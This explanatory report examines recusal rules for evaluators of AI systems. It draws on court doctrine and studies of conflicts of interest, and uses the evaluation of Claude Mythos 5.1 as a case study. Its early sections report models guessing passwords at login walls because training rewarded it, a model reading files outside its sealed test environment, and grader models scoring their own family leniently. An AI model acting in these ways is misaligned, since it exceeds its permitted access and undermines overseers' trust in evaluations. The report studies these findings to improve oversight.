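# Recusal rules for evaluators who have a stake in what they evaluate

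## Evaluators with a stake and the idea of recusal

Recusal is the withdrawal of a judge, official or reviewer from a case because that person stands to gain or lose by its outcome. The practice is best known from the courts, where a judge who owns shares in one of the parties will normally hand the case to a colleague. Journals and research funders expect much the same of their reviewers. The problem now also arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where developers rely partly on evaluators' judgments to decide how to train a system and whether to release it. In this report, an evaluator is any person, organisation or model whose verdict helps to train, rank, approve or restrict an AI system. Many evaluators work for the developer whose system they judge. Others need the developer's cooperation to do their work, and some are AI models that the developer built.

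Evaluators' verdicts may soon matter much more, because California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions persisted about the field's independence.

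### The evaluators of one model

In September 2026 Anthropic released a model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users and Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards, for the general public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors in November. The older pair is still a good example because the test results published with it, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), show who judged the model at each stage.

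Judging starts during training. Once a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer shapes it further by rewarding some outputs over others. Some of the judgments come from raters, people whom Anthropic engages through data-work platforms to choose the answers they prefer, assess safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Other judgments are automatic. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and either a fixed program or a grader model scores each attempt. A grader model is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems.

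These scores affect how the finished model behaves. Some training tasks for Mythos 5.1 opened on a login screen without supplying a password, and the scoring favoured attempts that guessed one. Anthropic then built a separate test with login walls and saw the same unwanted behaviour: every production Claude model it tried, including Mythos 5.1, guessed at credentials in every run.

Before release, red-teamers attack a model or its safeguards to find failures before others do. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assembled specialists from inside and outside the company in fields such as virology and chemical defence. They worked mostly with an earlier version that lacked the usual safeguards, tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with it, and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. The ratings helped determine whether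 the model had crossed a threshold in Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, and therefore which safeguards it needed. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce specialists needed to make a novel weapon, but it still restricted sensitive biological uses.

Claude Mythos 5 did much of the judging of its successor Mythos 5.1's general conduct. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which an investigator model probed Mythos 5.1 in simulated situations and a judge model scored what it did on several dozen dimensions. Mythos 5 and a variant of it without safeguards served as investigators, and Mythos 5 also served as the judge.

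Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and outside assessors had a smaller part. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. It had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own, but it relied mainly on what it knew of earlier models and on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Like Anthropic, METR thought the model probably couldn't automate frontier projects that last several weeks. METR also assessed the model's successor, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers that report.

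Anthropic draws on assessments of this kind for its safety case, a structured argument that the risks of a system are acceptably low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents the part about misbehaving models as a series of numbered claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. METR gathered evidence on research ability but did not review the whole case or try to verify that the model complied with any company threshold. Anthropic again used Mythos 5, this time with access to most of the staff's internal discussion, to check its account of the model's conduct. The resulting review described the draft as accurate and candid, with reservations about what it left out. Anthropic decides whether to launch, taking outside testers' findings into account.

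### Stake, bias and plain error

Nearly all these evaluators have some tie to Anthropic. Employees depend on it for their jobs and raters for some of their pay. METR needed Anthropic's permission to test an unreleased model, and the judge in the conduct audit is an Anthropic product. These ties don't show that any verdict was wrong. In ordinary speech, "biased" covers several things that a recusal rule has to distinguish.

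An evaluator has a stake when it, or someone it is tied to, gains or loses from the verdict. A grader model whose developer sells the systems it scores therefore has a stake. The definition leaves open whether a model could have interests of its own. A conflict of interest exists when a stake could sway a judgement that ought to serve another purpose, even if it doesn't. Bias exists when the verdicts themselves systematically favour one side.

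Bias and a stake can each occur without the other. A rater who always prefers the longer of two answers, whoever wrote it, is biased but has no stake. Recusal would achieve little, because the rater would have the same bias in the next case. A salaried red-teamer with shares in the company has a large stake but is not biased if they report every successful attack, including the one that delays the launch.

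Bias can also enter through the set-up of a test. Gray Swan, a security firm whose automated attacker Anthropic used, discovered a mistake in results it had supplied for earlier system cards. It had labelled some runs as having the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off when a changed default had left it on. With the settings corrected, attacks on Claude Opus 5 in computer-use tasks succeeded 3.57% of the time without reasoning and 0.18% of the time with it, so the wrong label probably made the model look much more resistant to attack without reasoning than it was. The changed default is enough to explain the mistake, and the account contains no evidence of a motive.

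Random errors tend to cancel out when ratings are averaged, so a larger panel reduces their effect. Quadrupling the number of independent experts halves the typical random error of the average, but it does not remove a bias that the whole panel shares. Two of Anthropic's chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With only three ratings, one cannot tell whether the difference is due to chance or to one expert approaching the task differently.

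Incompetence is a different problem, since an incompetent evaluator lacks the means to answer the question. Anthropic has doubts of this sort about one biology test, whose automatic scorer can fail designs that would work and pass designs that would not. A more disinterested scorer that applied the same rules would make the same errors. Recusal addresses harm caused by a stake, so a developer that uses it whenever a verdict looks wrong will often remove the wrong evaluator.

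### Why a conflict lies in the situation

A recusal rule has to identify conflicts before anyone knows how the evaluator will decide. The usual method comes from medical ethics, where the political theorist Dennis Thompson distinguished primary from secondary interests in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993). A primary interest is the purpose that a professional role exists to serve, such as the welfare of a patient or the integrity of research. Secondary interests are other things a professional may care about, such as money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. For someone who evaluates an AI system, the primary interest is an accurate verdict for the people who will rely on it. A renewed contract or access to the next model would be a secondary interest.

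The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written by an American committee on medicine, built on Thompson's distinction. It defined a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of undue influence on professional judgement. On this definition, the conflict lies in the person's situation, and it exists even if the person is entirely honest and never gives way to it.

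Outsiders can seldom establish an evaluator's motives. This was the committee's answer to people with a conflict, who often say that they would never let money influence them and that their record proves it. A clinical trial involves many small decisions, most of them impractical to review, and a serious inquiry into why someone made them would be slow and intrusive. Evaluators may not know their own motives either. The US government's Office of Research Integrity warns that researchers can let other interests take precedence "knowingly or unknowingly", and the Online Ethics Center's *Topics* treats unintentional bias as potentially a worse threat than deliberate misconduct, because the biased person is unaware that anything has changed.

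Most people who depend on a professional's decision cannot assess it, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. Professionals therefore can't reasonably ask to be judged on their decisions alone, without regard to their finances. The same applies to AI, where a customer who could check a red-team report would have had little need for the red team. A financial stake can also weaken public confidence, since even a sound verdict may fail to persuade people when the evaluator had an obvious reason to reach it.

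The argument about motives is weaker for grader models. Nobody can rerun a doctor's decision without the drug company's money, but a developer can give a model the same transcript twice and change only the name of the supposed author. Anthropic did this with transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, and Mythos 5.1 scored them more leniently by 0.1 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written them. Developers can therefore get some proof of a grader's bias, and a recusal rule could in principle wait for it. But such a test measures bias only under the conditions tried. In this test a label named the author, and a grader that recognised a related model's style without a label might be biased by a different amount.

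Conflicts also vary in severity, which the National Academies committee measured by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the possible harm. Likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The seriousness of the harm depends on what is at risk, how far the consequences reach and whether anyone independent reviews the decision. By these criteria, a rater who compares pairs of answers under fixed instructions has a mild conflict, even though the company pays for every label. The conflict is serious for an employee who chooses which attacks to try, decides which successes count and writes the summary for the launch decision. The committee noted that policies focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than other interests, but did not claim that money corrupts more.

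### What recusal does and what it costs

Recusal removes an evaluator from the case in which they have a stake but lets them judge other cases. With disclosure, the evaluator stays on the case, and those who rely on the verdict are told about the stake. With blinding, the evaluator doesn't know whose work they are judging, so the stake has less influence on the verdict. Disqualification bars the evaluator from a role or a whole class of cases.

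Any rule that excludes people for being close to a system will often exclude those who know it best. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, wrote in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that developers who assess their own systems benefit from access to the relevant material but may be more forgiving than outsiders. The agency judged internal evaluation to be the more mature practice at the time, but unlikely to suffice. The same problem arises in medicine, where the National Academies committee would in exceptional cases let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design an early trial of it, because safe use of the treatment may depend on what the scientist knows.

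Evaluators close to a system can also miss problems. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its internal tests, caught several recent incidents, including one in which Fable 5.1 read files outside the sealed environment of a test. One response is to bring outsiders closer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, which would make them embedded evaluators, assessors who work inside a company and see nearly what its staff see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. Fuller access would give evaluators more knowledge of the system, but it would also lengthen and deepen their relationship with the company, which is one factor that worsens a conflict of interest.

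The difficulty takes a different form in each of three test cases. In one, a grader model scores a system from its own model family, meaning models from one developer that share architecture, training data or ancestry. Mythos 5 did this when it judged Mythos 5.1. In another, a red-teamer's employer wants to release the model the red-teamer is attacking, and is also best placed to explain how that model works.

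The remaining case is the rater who has strong political or moral convictions but may have no money at stake. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some outside evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts catastrophe from AI among its chief concerns. Such attacks treat a conviction as though it were a stake, but the same conviction may have led the evaluator to learn the subject.

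## How courts decide that a judge must step aside

The oldest rule of recusal is the maxim that no one may be a judge in their own cause. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009) quoted James Madison's reason for it: a man's "interest would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". English courts applied the maxim to financial interests, however small, and to hardly anything else. The common law did not disqualify judges for prejudice. In one case described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), two justices of the peace ordered a pauper to leave a parish. The order was invalid because one of the justices lived there and was liable for the local tax that supported the poor.

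Many American courts and legislatures found the old rule too strict about money. In Charleston, a city judge could fine a non-resident up to $20 even though the judge, as a citizen, had a share in the city's income. A South Carolina court allowed this, remarking that even an expert would struggle to calculate the judge's share of the $20. Others thought the old rule was too lax about conflicts that didn't involve money. Modern law therefore uses both bright-line rules, which depend on a fact anyone can check, such as whether the judge owns shares in a party, and standards, which require a judgement about the whole situation.

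### One statute with both tests

Section 455 of title 28 of the U.S. Code governs when federal judges must step aside. Subsection (b) mostly sets bright-line rules. A judge must withdraw if he, his spouse or a minor child in his household has a financial interest in a party. That includes ownership "however small", so a single share is enough. Shares held through a mutual fund don't count unless the judge helps to manage the fund.

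The list also covers prior involvement. A judge may not hear a matter in which he once acted as a lawyer, or one that a colleague in his law practice handled while they worked together. A judge who used to be a government lawyer must withdraw if he took part in the case or expressed an opinion on its merits in that job. A judge must also withdraw if a party, a party's director or a lawyer in the case is related to him or his spouse within the third degree, which includes uncles and nieces. A few entries on the list are less clear-cut, such as "personal bias or prejudice", because someone has to determine whether it exists.

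The standard in subsection (a) requires a judge to withdraw whenever "his impartiality might reasonably be questioned", and courts apply it by imagining a reasonable observer who knows the facts. The judge's own confidence in his fairness does not matter. It mattered more under the version in force at the time of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). That version required a judge to withdraw if he had a "substantial interest", but left it to "his opinion" whether a connection to a party made it improper for him to sit. Justice William Rehnquist decided that he could sit in that case, although he had testified on related issues to a Senate subcommittee for the Justice Department. Congress rewrote the statute in 1974.

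### Tumey: a judge paid from fines

Section 455 does not bind state judges. They follow their states' own codes, and the constitutional guarantee of due process sets a minimum standard, which the Supreme Court has defined case by case.

In the 1920s Ohio let village mayors try alcohol offences without a jury. Mayor Pugh of North College Hill, a village of 1,104 people, convicted a man named Tumey of possessing liquor and fined him $100. The mayor received $12 in costs, which he would not have received if he had acquitted Tumey. Over about seven months he made $696.35 from such costs on top of his salary, and the village took $4,471.25 in fines for its general uses. When a majority of the voters petitioned against the arrangement, Pugh replied that he would carry on the "Liquor Court" if the village needed the money.

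The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction on two grounds. Pugh had a direct financial interest in convicting, and as the village's chief executive he also had an official motive to raise money for it. The justices asked whether the procedure offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge", though they accepted that some mayors would never let $12 sway them. Pugh had to convict to be paid, even though, as Ohio had pointed out, he imposed the minimum fine and would have earned no more from a larger one.

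Two later cases about mayors show when a financial link to fines disqualifies a judge. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction even though fines went into the fund that paid the mayor's salary, because his duties were purely judicial and he was paid the same whether he convicted or acquitted. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the mayor kept none of the fines, but the Court held that he could not sit as judge because he was responsible for the village's finances and his court supplied a substantial part of its revenue. The chance of a fresh trial in another court did not change the result, because the defendant was entitled to an impartial judge the first time.

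### Caperton: a campaign benefactor

The Caperton case involved much larger sums and no payment to the judge. In 2002 a West Virginia jury ordered the coal company A. T. Massey to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his businesses. Before the appeal, the state held an election for its highest court. Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, gave the legal maximum of $1,000 to the campaign of a challenger, Brent Benjamin. He also gave almost $2.5 million to a political group that supported Benjamin and spent just over $500,000 on his own advertising and mailings. In total, he spent more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined and three times as much as Benjamin's own committee.

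Benjamin won with 53.3% of the vote. He refused three times to step aside and twice joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the verdict. Two of his colleagues withdrew before the second vote. One had holidayed with Blankenship on the French Riviera while the case was pending, and the other had publicly criticised Blankenship's part in the election.

The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Benjamin should have withdrawn too. In the majority opinion, Justice Anthony Kennedy considered how Blankenship's spending compared with other spending in the election, its apparent effect on the result, and its timing. Blankenship spent the money after the verdict, when anyone could foresee that whoever won the election would hear the appeal, so he had come close to choosing the judge in his own case. Kennedy did not question Benjamin's sincerity, and nobody alleged a deal.

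Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that nobody could apply such a test. He listed forty questions it left open, including how much money is too much, how long the probability of bias lasts, and whether a judge might feel a "debt of hostility" towards someone who spent heavily against him. Roberts argued that judges would have to act as political scientists, economists and psychologists to answer them. He also disputed that the case was extreme, since Benjamin's campaign controlled only $1,000 of the money. Finally, he pointed to a rule on double punishment that the Court had announced in 1989 for "the rare case" and abandoned eight years later, after it had produced a wide variety of new claims.

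Kennedy replied that the earlier rulings on mayors had caused no flood of motions, and that state codes, which are stricter than the Constitution, would resolve most disputes. Dorf on Law's *Recusal and Due Process* (2009) called many of the forty questions good exam material but doubted that they proved Roberts's point. That doubt seems fair, since a standard can settle extreme cases without settling middling ones, and most legal standards do. Still, Roberts was right that the middling cases are a problem, because a judge or litigant who faces one can't know the answer in advance.

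### Williams: a former prosecutor on the bench

Prior involvement can disqualify a judge who has no money at stake. According to Justia's *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), Ronald Castille, then Philadelphia's district attorney, approved a request to seek the death penalty against Terry Williams. Decades later, a lower court stayed the execution after finding that the trial prosecutor had suppressed evidence. The state appealed to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, where Castille was by then chief justice. He denied Williams's recusal motion without explanation, declined to refer it to his colleagues, and joined the decision that reinstated the death sentence.

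The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Castille by five votes to three, as ABA Journal's *DA-turned-justice violated due process by refusing to recuse in inmate's appeal* reported. The Court reasoned that he had been personally and significantly involved in a critical decision, because prosecutors could not have pursued a death sentence without his authorisation. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS* (2016) also highlighted a passage on the danger of bias, which said that a judge in Castille's position would find it hard not to read the findings of misconduct as criticism of his former office and his own leadership.

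Pennsylvania argued that Williams needed no remedy because Castille was only one justice among several. The Court refused to consider whether his vote had changed the result. According to SCOTUSblog, judges deliberate in confidence and influence one another, so outsiders cannot know what the others would have done without one of them.

### Waiver, the duty to sit and necessity

Three further doctrines determine what happens once someone has raised a conflict. The first is waiver. Under section 455, the parties may not waive any ground listed in subsection (b), but they may waive a doubt that arises only under the general standard if the judge first discloses its basis on the record. Letting parties waive any ground would put them in an awkward position, since the judge asking for their consent is about to decide their case. The statute is more flexible when a judge has already devoted substantial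 time to a case. If he then discovers that his household owns shares in a party, he can sell the shares and stay, unless the outcome could substantially affect their value.

The second doctrine is the duty to sit, which requires a judge with no ground for withdrawal to hear the case, however unpleasant or unpopular it is. Rehnquist relied on this duty in his *Laird* memorandum and described it as equal in strength to the duty to withdraw. He added that nobody can replace a missing Supreme Court justice, so a recusal can leave the court evenly split and the ruling below in place. The duty also protects each party by preventing the other from getting rid of an unsympathetic judge just by complaining.

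The rule of necessity lets a judge hear a case when every available judge has the same conflict. Wiggin and Dana (2019) trace it to England in 1430. Its best-known modern use is *United States v. Will* (1980), in which federal judges sued over laws that cancelled their pay increases. Every federal judge had money at stake, including the justices who would hear the final appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court held that section 455 did not disqualify them all, because that would have left the litigants without a court. It then ruled for the judges on some of the disputed years and against them on others. The rule did not apply in *Tumey*, because Ohio had other judges without the mayor's interest.

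### What a line costs and what a standard costs

A bright-line rule is easy to apply. A clerk with a list of shareholdings can do most of the checking before a case begins, and nobody has to accuse the judge of anything. But the rule can remove a judge unnecessarily or fail to remove one who should step aside. Section 455(b) disqualifies a judge who owns one share in a vast company, although no sensible person would expect it to affect the ruling. A rule about share ownership would also have left Benjamin on the Caperton case, because he had no ownership stake in the outcome. People who know where the line is can also plan around it.

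A standard can cover a judge's campaign benefactor or holiday companion, but its application must be argued in each case, and the challenged judge often decides. In his separate dissent in *Caperton*, Justice Antonin Scalia warned that vague grounds let lawyers use recusal as a tactic. A standard also has no natural limit. Roberts noted that friendship, club membership and religious affiliation could all suggest a "probability of bias", though none had ever been a constitutional ground for disqualification.

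The choice between a fixed rule and case-by-case review depends largely on how many cases there are and how easily someone else can take over. A fixed rule avoids a great deal of argument, and its occasional needless exclusions do little harm when replacements are easy to find. If the excluded person is one of the few who can do the job, each mistake does more harm and a closer look is worthwhile.

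### An employee with shares

Section 455(b) would exclude an employee who evaluates the company's model and owns any of its shares, because the company is in effect a party and the employee owns part of it. Under the due process cases, the size of the possible gain matters. If the employee's shares are worth $200,000 and a favourable verdict would raise their price by 2%, the employee stands to gain $4,000, which would tempt an average person at least as much as Mayor Pugh's $12. With $500 of shares, the gain would be $10, and a court might well call it trifling.

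Selling the shares would not be enough under a strict reading of the statute, because its definition of a financial interest includes being an "active participant in the affairs of a party", which describes most employees. Applying this definition literally to AI companies would end internal evaluation.

*Dugan* suggests a more workable distinction. A red-teamer who only tests models, for a salary that doesn't depend on the findings, resembles the salaried mayor in that case. One whose bonus depends on meeting a launch date is in Pugh's position. A manager who answers for the company's revenue and also signs off the safety tests is in the position of the mayor of Monroeville, even without shares or a bonus. *Williams* adds a ground unrelated to pay. An employee who chose a model's safeguards should not later rule on whether they were adequate.

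Waiver is poorly suited to evaluations by a developer's own employees. In court, two opposing parties can agree to keep a judge. A developer that consents to its own employee's verdict is waiving a protection meant for the users and regulators who will rely on the result. Consent would be meaningful only if they gave it after full disclosure, and users in particular have no obvious way to do so.

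### A grader from the same family

A grader model that scores a relative fits the list much less well. It owns nothing, so the ban on financial interests doesn't apply and it has nothing to sell. It also has no public reputation or career that a low score for its successor could damage, whereas Castille might have read the findings of misconduct as an attack on his record.

The developer has money and a reputation, though, and *Monroeville* shows that a judge can be unfit because of what someone else will gain. The analogy is imperfect because the mayor knew about the village's budget and had to balance it, while a grader may receive only a transcript and a scoring guide. *Caperton* is a closer parallel, since a developer that trains the grader, writes its instructions and selects it has chosen the judge in its own case. That objection applies to the developer's choice whatever model family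 the grader belongs to. It would still apply if the developer tried several models and picked a rival's because it was the most lenient.

The kinship ground for recusal exists because affection and shared finances could bias a judge toward a relative. With related models, the worry is instead that shared training gives them the same tastes and blind spots. A developer could count steps of descent between models much as lawyers count them between cousins, but experiments would be needed to show whether shared training has this effect and at what distance it fades.

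The rule on prior involvement needs a similar adjustment. Claude Mythos 5 judged the conduct of Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's audit and then helped to check the company's account of that conduct. In a court this would look like Castille's error. But a human judge finds it hard to put an earlier decision out of his mind, whereas a new session of a model has no memory of the earlier one unless someone supplies the record. If the model overlooked a kind of misbehaviour in the audit, however, it will probably overlook it again in the review. The two roles should still go to different models, to avoid repeated errors rather than to guard against pride in an earlier decision.

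The general standard can apply to a grader with little change. A reasonable observer who learned that a company's own model had approved its next product would have doubts about the company. The developer can investigate those doubts. If five graders score the same transcripts independently, it can remove the scores of the grader from its own model family and recalculate. If the result stays the same, the conflict did no harm in that instance, provided the other four graders don't share the same bias. The justices in *Williams* had no way to do this with Castille's vote.

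A developer owes a model no duty to let it grade and can usually rent another company's model within minutes, so a plea of necessity will seldom succeed. A second copy of the same grader would have the same bias, so it can't serve as a substitute. The ease of copying also makes it more harmful to leave a biased grader in place, because one model can score every session in an audit and repeat a small error throughout. These reasons favour a bright-line rule that no model scores its own family when another can do the work. Necessity would cover the exceptions, such as when the transcripts are too sensitive to send to a competitor or when no outside model can follow them.

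## What financial interests do to expert judgement in science and medicine

In *Tumey*, the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that $12 could tempt an average person to convict, without any data on whether it did. Researchers in accounting, pollution control and medicine have since compared the judgements of experts who had a stake with those of experts who had none or a different one. In most of these studies, experts tended to favour the side that paid them, but estimates of the effect's size differ, and only some of the studies can show that the stake caused it.

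### Auditors who know who hired them

Investors rely on auditors to check a company's accounts, but the company hires and pays the auditor. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of America's four largest accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they worked for an outside investor considering putting money into it. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount.

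The difference of eight percentage points is modest, but the experiment did little to produce it. The auditors didn't have to justify their answers to anyone, and they had reason to guard against bias. All had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The auditors may have believed their verdicts or may just have been obliging a client. To find out which, Moore and his co-authors ran two more experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers who were not professionals. Each group of four had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and everyone read the same file on a company for sale. The buyer and seller each stated what they thought it was worth, and their agents endorsed the figure or suggested another. Each agent then gave an estimate that only the experimenter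 would see. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose estimate came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

The agents therefore had a reason to set their loyalties aside, but most didn't. In the first of these experiments, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the other experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were.

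The agents had seen their own side's figure before they made an estimate, and higher figures tended to go with higher estimates. When Moore and colleagues controlled for this, the agents' side still made a difference. The researchers suggest that once people have adopted one side's point of view, arguments for that side come to mind more easily, so people who later try to be neutral start with more reasons in its favour.

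They also varied the agents' pay. Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more if their side got a better price, and some depended on their principal for future business. The type of pay had no detectable effect on the private estimates. This is only weak evidence that money is harmless, because only a few dollars were at stake and each combination of side and pay had about nine agents. There is much stronger evidence that people lean towards the side they work for, since that effect appeared in both experiments.

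Agents on a flat fee gained nothing by favouring their side, but favoured it anyway. This complicates the lesson of *Dugan*, in which a fixed salary was enough to let a mayor sit as judge. However, the agents had spent the session acting for their side, so they are less like a red-teamer, whose job is to attack the company's product, than like an employee who has helped to plan a launch and must then give a neutral opinion on whether the model is ready.

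### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Experiments in which volunteers bargain over an imaginary company can show how a bias arises, but not how much harm it does in a working system of inspection. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied such a system with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and an audit firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row.

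The safeguards did not work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, less than it cost to take all the measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but independent engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, while the engineers found 19% there. Many auditors were evidently making up passing numbers that would not attract attention.

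In the two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 factories to a new arrangement. They chose each of these factories' auditors at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Under the old system, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and the factories responded by polluting less.

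Because the researchers assigned factories at random, the new arrangement must have caused the improvement. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so a few bad firms can't explain the dishonesty under the old system. The same firms told the truth more often when their income didn't depend on the factory and someone checked their work.

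The experiment can't separate those two influences because it introduced all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other, since without repeat visits a factory could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business. Some false reporting remained even with all the changes in place. Auditors under the new rules put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

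The researchers in Gujarat removed most of the evaluators' stake without requiring any of them to step aside, which is sometimes a better remedy than recusal. An AI developer that selects and pays its own assessor has much the same arrangement as the factories had before the reform. Copying the reform would be harder, though, because an engineer can check a reading by measuring the smoke from a chimney again, while a second assessor may disagree about whether a model is dangerous without showing that the first was wrong.

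### Sponsored drug studies and the choice of question

There is much more evidence from medicine, but it is less clear about cause. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The review was done for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, and its search ran to February 2015. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, the first ratio would imply about 76 of every 100 industry-sponsored ones. The review could combine only four papers on harmful effects, and the result was too imprecise to show a difference in either direction.

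Companies choose what to study, so sponsors were not assigned to these studies at random. A company will usually pay for a large trial only after smaller ones have gone well, so its trials should succeed more often even if everyone involved is honest. It may also compare its drug with a weak alternative, in which case the trial accurately answers a question the company chose because the answer would be flattering. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, accepts that sponsorship works partly in this way. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that she and her co-authors list several ways to influence a study, including how sponsors frame the question and design the research, selective reporting, and "spin" in the conclusions.

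Some of the review's findings fit this objection. Sponsored studies did no worse than others on most standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers could tell which treatment the next patient would receive, and they did better on blinding. Careless methods therefore don't explain the favourable results. But conclusions matched results only 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in others. The choice of question can't easily explain that difference, because the comparison is between each study's conclusions and its own results. The difference suggests that someone interpreted the results generously, although the evidence comes from only six papers.

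Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but comparisons of this kind cannot establish that sponsorship is the cause. Their figures probably combine a stake's effect on judgement with its effect on which questions researchers ask, and do not show how large each effect is. Recusal can help only with the effect on judgement. If a developer decides which tests to run on a model, an assessor with no stake may score them faultlessly and still give a misleading picture of the model.

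### Votes on the FDA's advisory committees

Members of a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee all vote on the same question about the same drug, which makes it easier to compare those who have financial ties with those who don't. Pham-Kanter (2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial tie only to the company that made the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. If 60% of untied members voted for a drug, about 69% of those tied only to its maker would do so. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had almost five times the odds of members with no ties.

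FDA advisory committee members with ties to both the company and its competitors were slightly more likely to support the drug than members with no ties, but the difference was well within the range of chance (odds ratio 1.16). According to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), members who had taken honoraria from both sides were less likely to support the drug than members with no ties.

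A plausible reason is that the stakes partly cancel out. An expert who owns shares in two rival companies may lose on one what she gains on the other. Someone who advises five companies also risks less by annoying one of them than someone with a single client does. The difference may also come from whom companies choose. Companies across an industry may all want an expert known for sound judgement, while a company choosing its own advisory board may prefer people who already believe in its drug. In that case, part of the fivefold difference would remain even if the company had paid nothing. Voting records can't show which explanation is right.

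The difference between having one tie and having several is also less certain than it looks. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range of about 0.8 to 1.75 for members with several ties, which includes the 1.49 for members with one. A rule that treats every evaluator with several clients as unconflicted would therefore be rash. The study also covers only people whom the FDA allowed to vote. Those with the most serious conflicts had presumably already been screened out, so the study may understate how much a stake would affect votes without screening.

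Two earlier studies, however, found no statistically significant link between financial ties and votes. The Pink Sheet reported that the campaign group Public Citizen examined 221 meetings and found only a weak relationship. Excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes, although the group still recommended recusal for those with large conflicts. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and judged the evidence on members' votes to be mixed.

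Experts with conflicts of interest don't always favour the drug. *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members* looked at votes on a Japanese guideline for gout and high uric acid. On one question, three of the eight members with conflicts wanted a firm recommendation against drug treatment, compared with two of the 18 without. Eight people are too few to support a general conclusion, but it is hard to see a bias towards industry in their votes on that question.

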